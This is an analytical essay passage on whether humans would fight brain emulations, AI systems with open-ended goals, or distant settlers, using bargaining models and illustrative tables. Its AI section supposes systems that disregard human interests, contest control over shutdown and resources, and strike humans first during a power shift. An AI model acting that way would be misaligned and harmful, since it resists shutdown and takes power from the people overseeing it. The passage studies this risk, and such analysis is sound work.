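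*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) gives the fullest account of how emulations, or "ems", might live beside humans. Hanson assumes that engineers learn to copy brains long before they can design other software as capable. Ems then copy themselves until wages barely pay for the computers they run on, and most ems are copies of about a thousand very productive people. In the book's introduction, the typical em lives in one of a few hot, crowded cities and runs about a thousand times faster than a human, and the economy doubles every month or so. Humans can no longer earn wages, but most live comfortably on their investments, far from the cities.

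Humans and ems would both want energy, land and computer hardware, and humans would own much of this at first. Going to space would help ems little, since a seven-month trip to Mars would feel like almost six centuries to an em running at a thousand times human speed. Hanson expects ems to leave the rest of the Earth to humans, though he adds "at least for a while" in the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*.

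They would also contest the law. Hanson thinks that one vote per em would work badly and that weighting votes by speed might work better. If the same rule applied to humans, each human's vote would count a thousandth as much as a typical em's, and humans would have almost no say in the laws that protected their property.

Hanson thinks ems might respect that property anyway, as workers today respect the property of retirees. Ems don't expect to become elderly humans, but they also age. Within a few centuries of experience, an em becomes too inflexible to compete and has to retire to a much slower speed, where it is about as easy to rob as a human. An em that helped make retirees' property insecure would therefore put its own retirement at risk.

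As Hanson says, this works only if humans and ems share the same or closely connected institutions and keep many social ties. The difference in speed would strain those ties. A one-minute pause by a human in conversation would feel like nearly seventeen hours to a typical em, unless the em slowed down to talk.

In a review on Econlib (2016), the economist Bryan Caplan objects that ems would live through millennia in one human year. He calculates that even if each generation of ems had only a 0.5 percent chance of seizing human property, the risk would be around 40 percent per human year. His figure implies about a hundred generations a year. If ems ran at a thousand times human speed and a generation lasted thirty years, there would be only 33 generations a year, and the risk would be about 15 percent, which is still alarming. The calculation also assumes that each generation decides independently,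 but an institution that had lasted thirty generations might be sturdier than a new one.

Speed matters as much in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (Eckersley and Sandberg, 2014), which concludes that emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. The online post *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* illustrates slow emulation. It estimates that each emulation would need the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, a powerful AI chip, and would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour to run at up to about five times human speed. That is $175 million to $700 million a year for one mind, which would be too expensive for anyone to raise an army of them. At that speed, Caplan's yearly risk would be below 0.1 percent.

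Eckersley and Sandberg also think the danger depends on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. They see emulation as comparatively safe if the law can enforce ownership of processor time, and as destabilising if processor time is easy to steal. Ems need processor time to run and to copy themselves. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Peter Eckersley, May 27, 2015* (2015), Eckersley says that an em with a thousand times more resources could copy itself to gain a thousand times the capacity, with all the copies working towards the same goal. A successful thief could therefore turn stolen computers into an army almost at once. Secure computers would also make it safer to publish the technology, whereas openness might add to the danger if computers were deeply insecure. Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively favour open research.

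Humans and ems could each fear the other. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* points out that a few big bombs could wipe out a population packed into a few cities. That would give humans a reason to strike first in a crisis and ems a reason to disarm them beforehand, though the bombs would also destroy the economy that humans live on. In a later Econlib post (2016), Caplan predicts that most ems would effectively be slaves, because humans and their legal systems would not regard them as human. Slaves have no property to lose in a revolt. Hanson accepts that slavery is possible but thinks low wages would remove most of the profit in it.

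Values matter less than power in this case. Ems start as copies of humans, and Hanson expects almost all of them to stay close to the range of human variation, even though selection would favour people who love work. If their growth is gradual and their computers are hard to break into, war with humans seems fairly unlikely. That judgment reverses if hardware is easy to steal, because neither side's property is then worth much and whoever steals first gains the most.

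### The emulation case in numbers

The numbers in this example are illustrative. They combine Spolaore and Wacziarg's preference model with Fearon's bargaining model.

Humans and ems start out equally strong. Each good is worth 100 to a side that likes it and 40 to a side that does not, and each side loses 25 by fighting. One dispute in five is over a shared good. Neither side minds what the other has. Populations with similar wants share a taste 80 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for populations with different wants.

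The middle columns give the share of disputes in which both sides would fight if they could not bargain. The last column is for a good that both sides like. It gives the shares one side could receive for which both sides would prefer the split to fighting. Each row after the first changes one input.

| Input changed | Similar wants | Unlike wants | Acceptable divisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 30% | 25 to 75 |
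| Half of disputes are over shared goods | 30% | 37.5% | 25 to 75 |
| Fighting costs each side 35 | 32% | 20% | 15 to 85 |
| Each side loses 0.2 for every unit the other gains | 84% | 90% | 33 to 67 |
| Ems' chance of winning rises from 50% to 60% in a year | 36% | 30% | None that would last |

At the start, different wants make war less likely, as Chu would predict, but they make it more likely when half of the disputes are over shared goods. With a higher cost of war, Chu's prediction holds again, because the two sides stop fighting over shared goods, where an even chance of getting one's way is worth only 30.

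Even mild dislike can make two sides fight over a good that neither much wants. Suppose the good is worth 40 to each. Without dislike, each would let the other have it, because an even chance of winning it is worth 20 and fighting loses 25. With dislike at 0.2, watching the other side enjoy the good leaves a side 8 worse off, while fighting leaves it only 4 worse off on average, so both fight. This happens whenever dislike exceeds about 0.11. A deal would still be possible, but within a narrower range. The row also assumes that populations with similar wants dislike each other as much as those with different wants do. If only populations with different wants disliked each other, the comparison would be 36 percent against 90.

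The power shift leaves the middle columns unchanged but rules out the deal. If next year counts for 90 percent as much as this year, humans can accept a rise in the ems' chance of winning from 50 to about 58 percent within a year. A faster rise gives humans a reason to attack at once. If a side's chance of winning equals its share of combined strength, ems can reach that limit by doubling their strength relative to humans about every two years. If their relative strength doubled every month, like Hanson's economy, their chance of winning would pass 58 percent in about two weeks.

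### AI systems with open-ended goals

Suppose a population of AI systems wants as much as possible of something humans don't value, and gives no weight to human interests. Humans would have an 80 percent chance of winning a war today, but only 20 percent in five years.

The two sides would compete for energy, chips and land for power stations, and for the authority to switch systems off or let them improve themselves. They would compete even if the systems had strange goals, because electricity is useful for nearly any goal. New supplies would ease the competition only for a while, since the systems could always use more.

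A bargain would probably fail. With the same discounting and losses from war as in the emulation example, a shift in power this large gives humans a reason to attack if it takes less than eight years, and here it takes five. The AI systems could foresee the attack and strike first.

Legal rights would give AIs something to lose as long as they needed human courts and trade. In AXRP's *48 - Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi argues that AIs would respect human property even after that need ended. The interview discusses a hard case for this view. In the early nineteenth century, British settlers in Tasmania drove the Aboriginal Tasmanians off their land and went on respecting one another's titles to it.

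War is therefore a serious danger during the years when either side might win. Most of this danger comes from the speed of the power shift, and it would be almost as great if the AI systems wanted houses and careers. It would fall more if they cared about humans and humans could verify this. Slower growth would change the forecast from war to peace, since the two sides could then renew their bargain each year. But it would not protect humans after the shift was complete, when they would depend on how much the AI systems cared about them.

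### Settlers who have diverged over centuries

Suppose settlers live on planets around other stars, the nearest ten light-years from Earth. Their settlements have been self-sufficient for centuries, the settlers have come to want very different things than people on Earth do, and no government rules both groups.

Settlements around different stars would have few rival goods to fight over. Everyone would still need energy and materials, but each settlement would have its own sun, and nobody could ship farmland home. Each would also make its own laws. The remaining disputes would be over the unsettled stars between them and over practices that one side thinks nobody should allow.

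Bargaining would be difficult if a serious dispute did arise. People on Earth would see the settlers' weapons as they were ten years earlier. If the settlers' strength doubled every two years, they would be 32 times as strong as they looked. No court could settle the matter, and the answer to a question would take twenty years to arrive. Unfamiliar values would add to the difficulty, because each side would find it harder to guess what the other regarded as a threat.

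Even so, war seems unlikely, mainly because distance makes conquest pointless. Values would matter little unless one side cared deeply about how the other lived. The forecast depends on whether the victim of an attack could strike back. If a single attack could prevent retaliation, a frightened settlement might decide that attacking was safer than waiting for news.

### The four results together

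The ratings of risk in this table are judgements from the stated assumptions, since nobody has data on any of these populations.

| Case | What is mainly contested | Effect of a larger value difference | Risk of war | Assumption that would reverse the answer if false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enhanced minority | Laws and public office | Raises the risk | Low | Both groups hold office |
| Emulations | Hardware, energy and property law | Small, in either direction | Fairly low | Hardware is hard to steal |
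| AI systems with open-ended goals | Energy, chips and control over shutdown | Small, apart from regard for humans | High while either side could win | Power shifts quickly |
| Distant settlers | Very little | Small, mostly through fear | Low | A victim could strike back |

### Three mistakes to look for

**Reading a gap in power as a gap in values.** Caplan's calculation of a 40 percent yearly risk depends entirely on how fast ems live, though it could be misread as a warning about alien minds. Hanson's ems already have roughly human wants, so giving them ordinary human wants would not remove the danger. The same review also predicts that ems would pose no serious threat, because employers would copy only docile people. That prediction does depend on values, and it would fail if the people copied were as ambitious and resentful as everyone else.

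**Applying findings about wars between states to a single society.** Guarnieri's evidence from inside countries suggests that enhanced citizens with unusual values would not live quietly beside their neighbours, even though Spolaore and Wacziarg's evidence shows that distantly related countries fight less. The evidence from inside countries applies when one government makes the laws for both sides, which isn't always obvious from where they live. Hanson's ems have their own cities, but if people followed his advice to mix human and em institutions, studies of civil conflict would be the better guide. That advice also has a drawback, because common institutions would turn more disputes into disputes over shared goods, where unlike values do the most harm.

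**Taking the absence of war as proof of safety.** In the Open Philanthropy conversation, Eckersley describes a world that starts with many types of emulation and ends with the type that reproduces most owning everything, perhaps without any violence. Humans could lose ground in the same way while growing richer. Hanson expects their total wealth to rise fast even as their share of all wealth falls. Suppose that humans own everything at first, the economy doubles every month, and human wealth doubles every two months. After a year, humans would be 64 times richer but would own about 1.6 percent of the economy. Their safety would depend on what they still had to buy and who made the laws. If the weaker side would lose whatever it refused to give up, it is safe only until the stronger side demands something.
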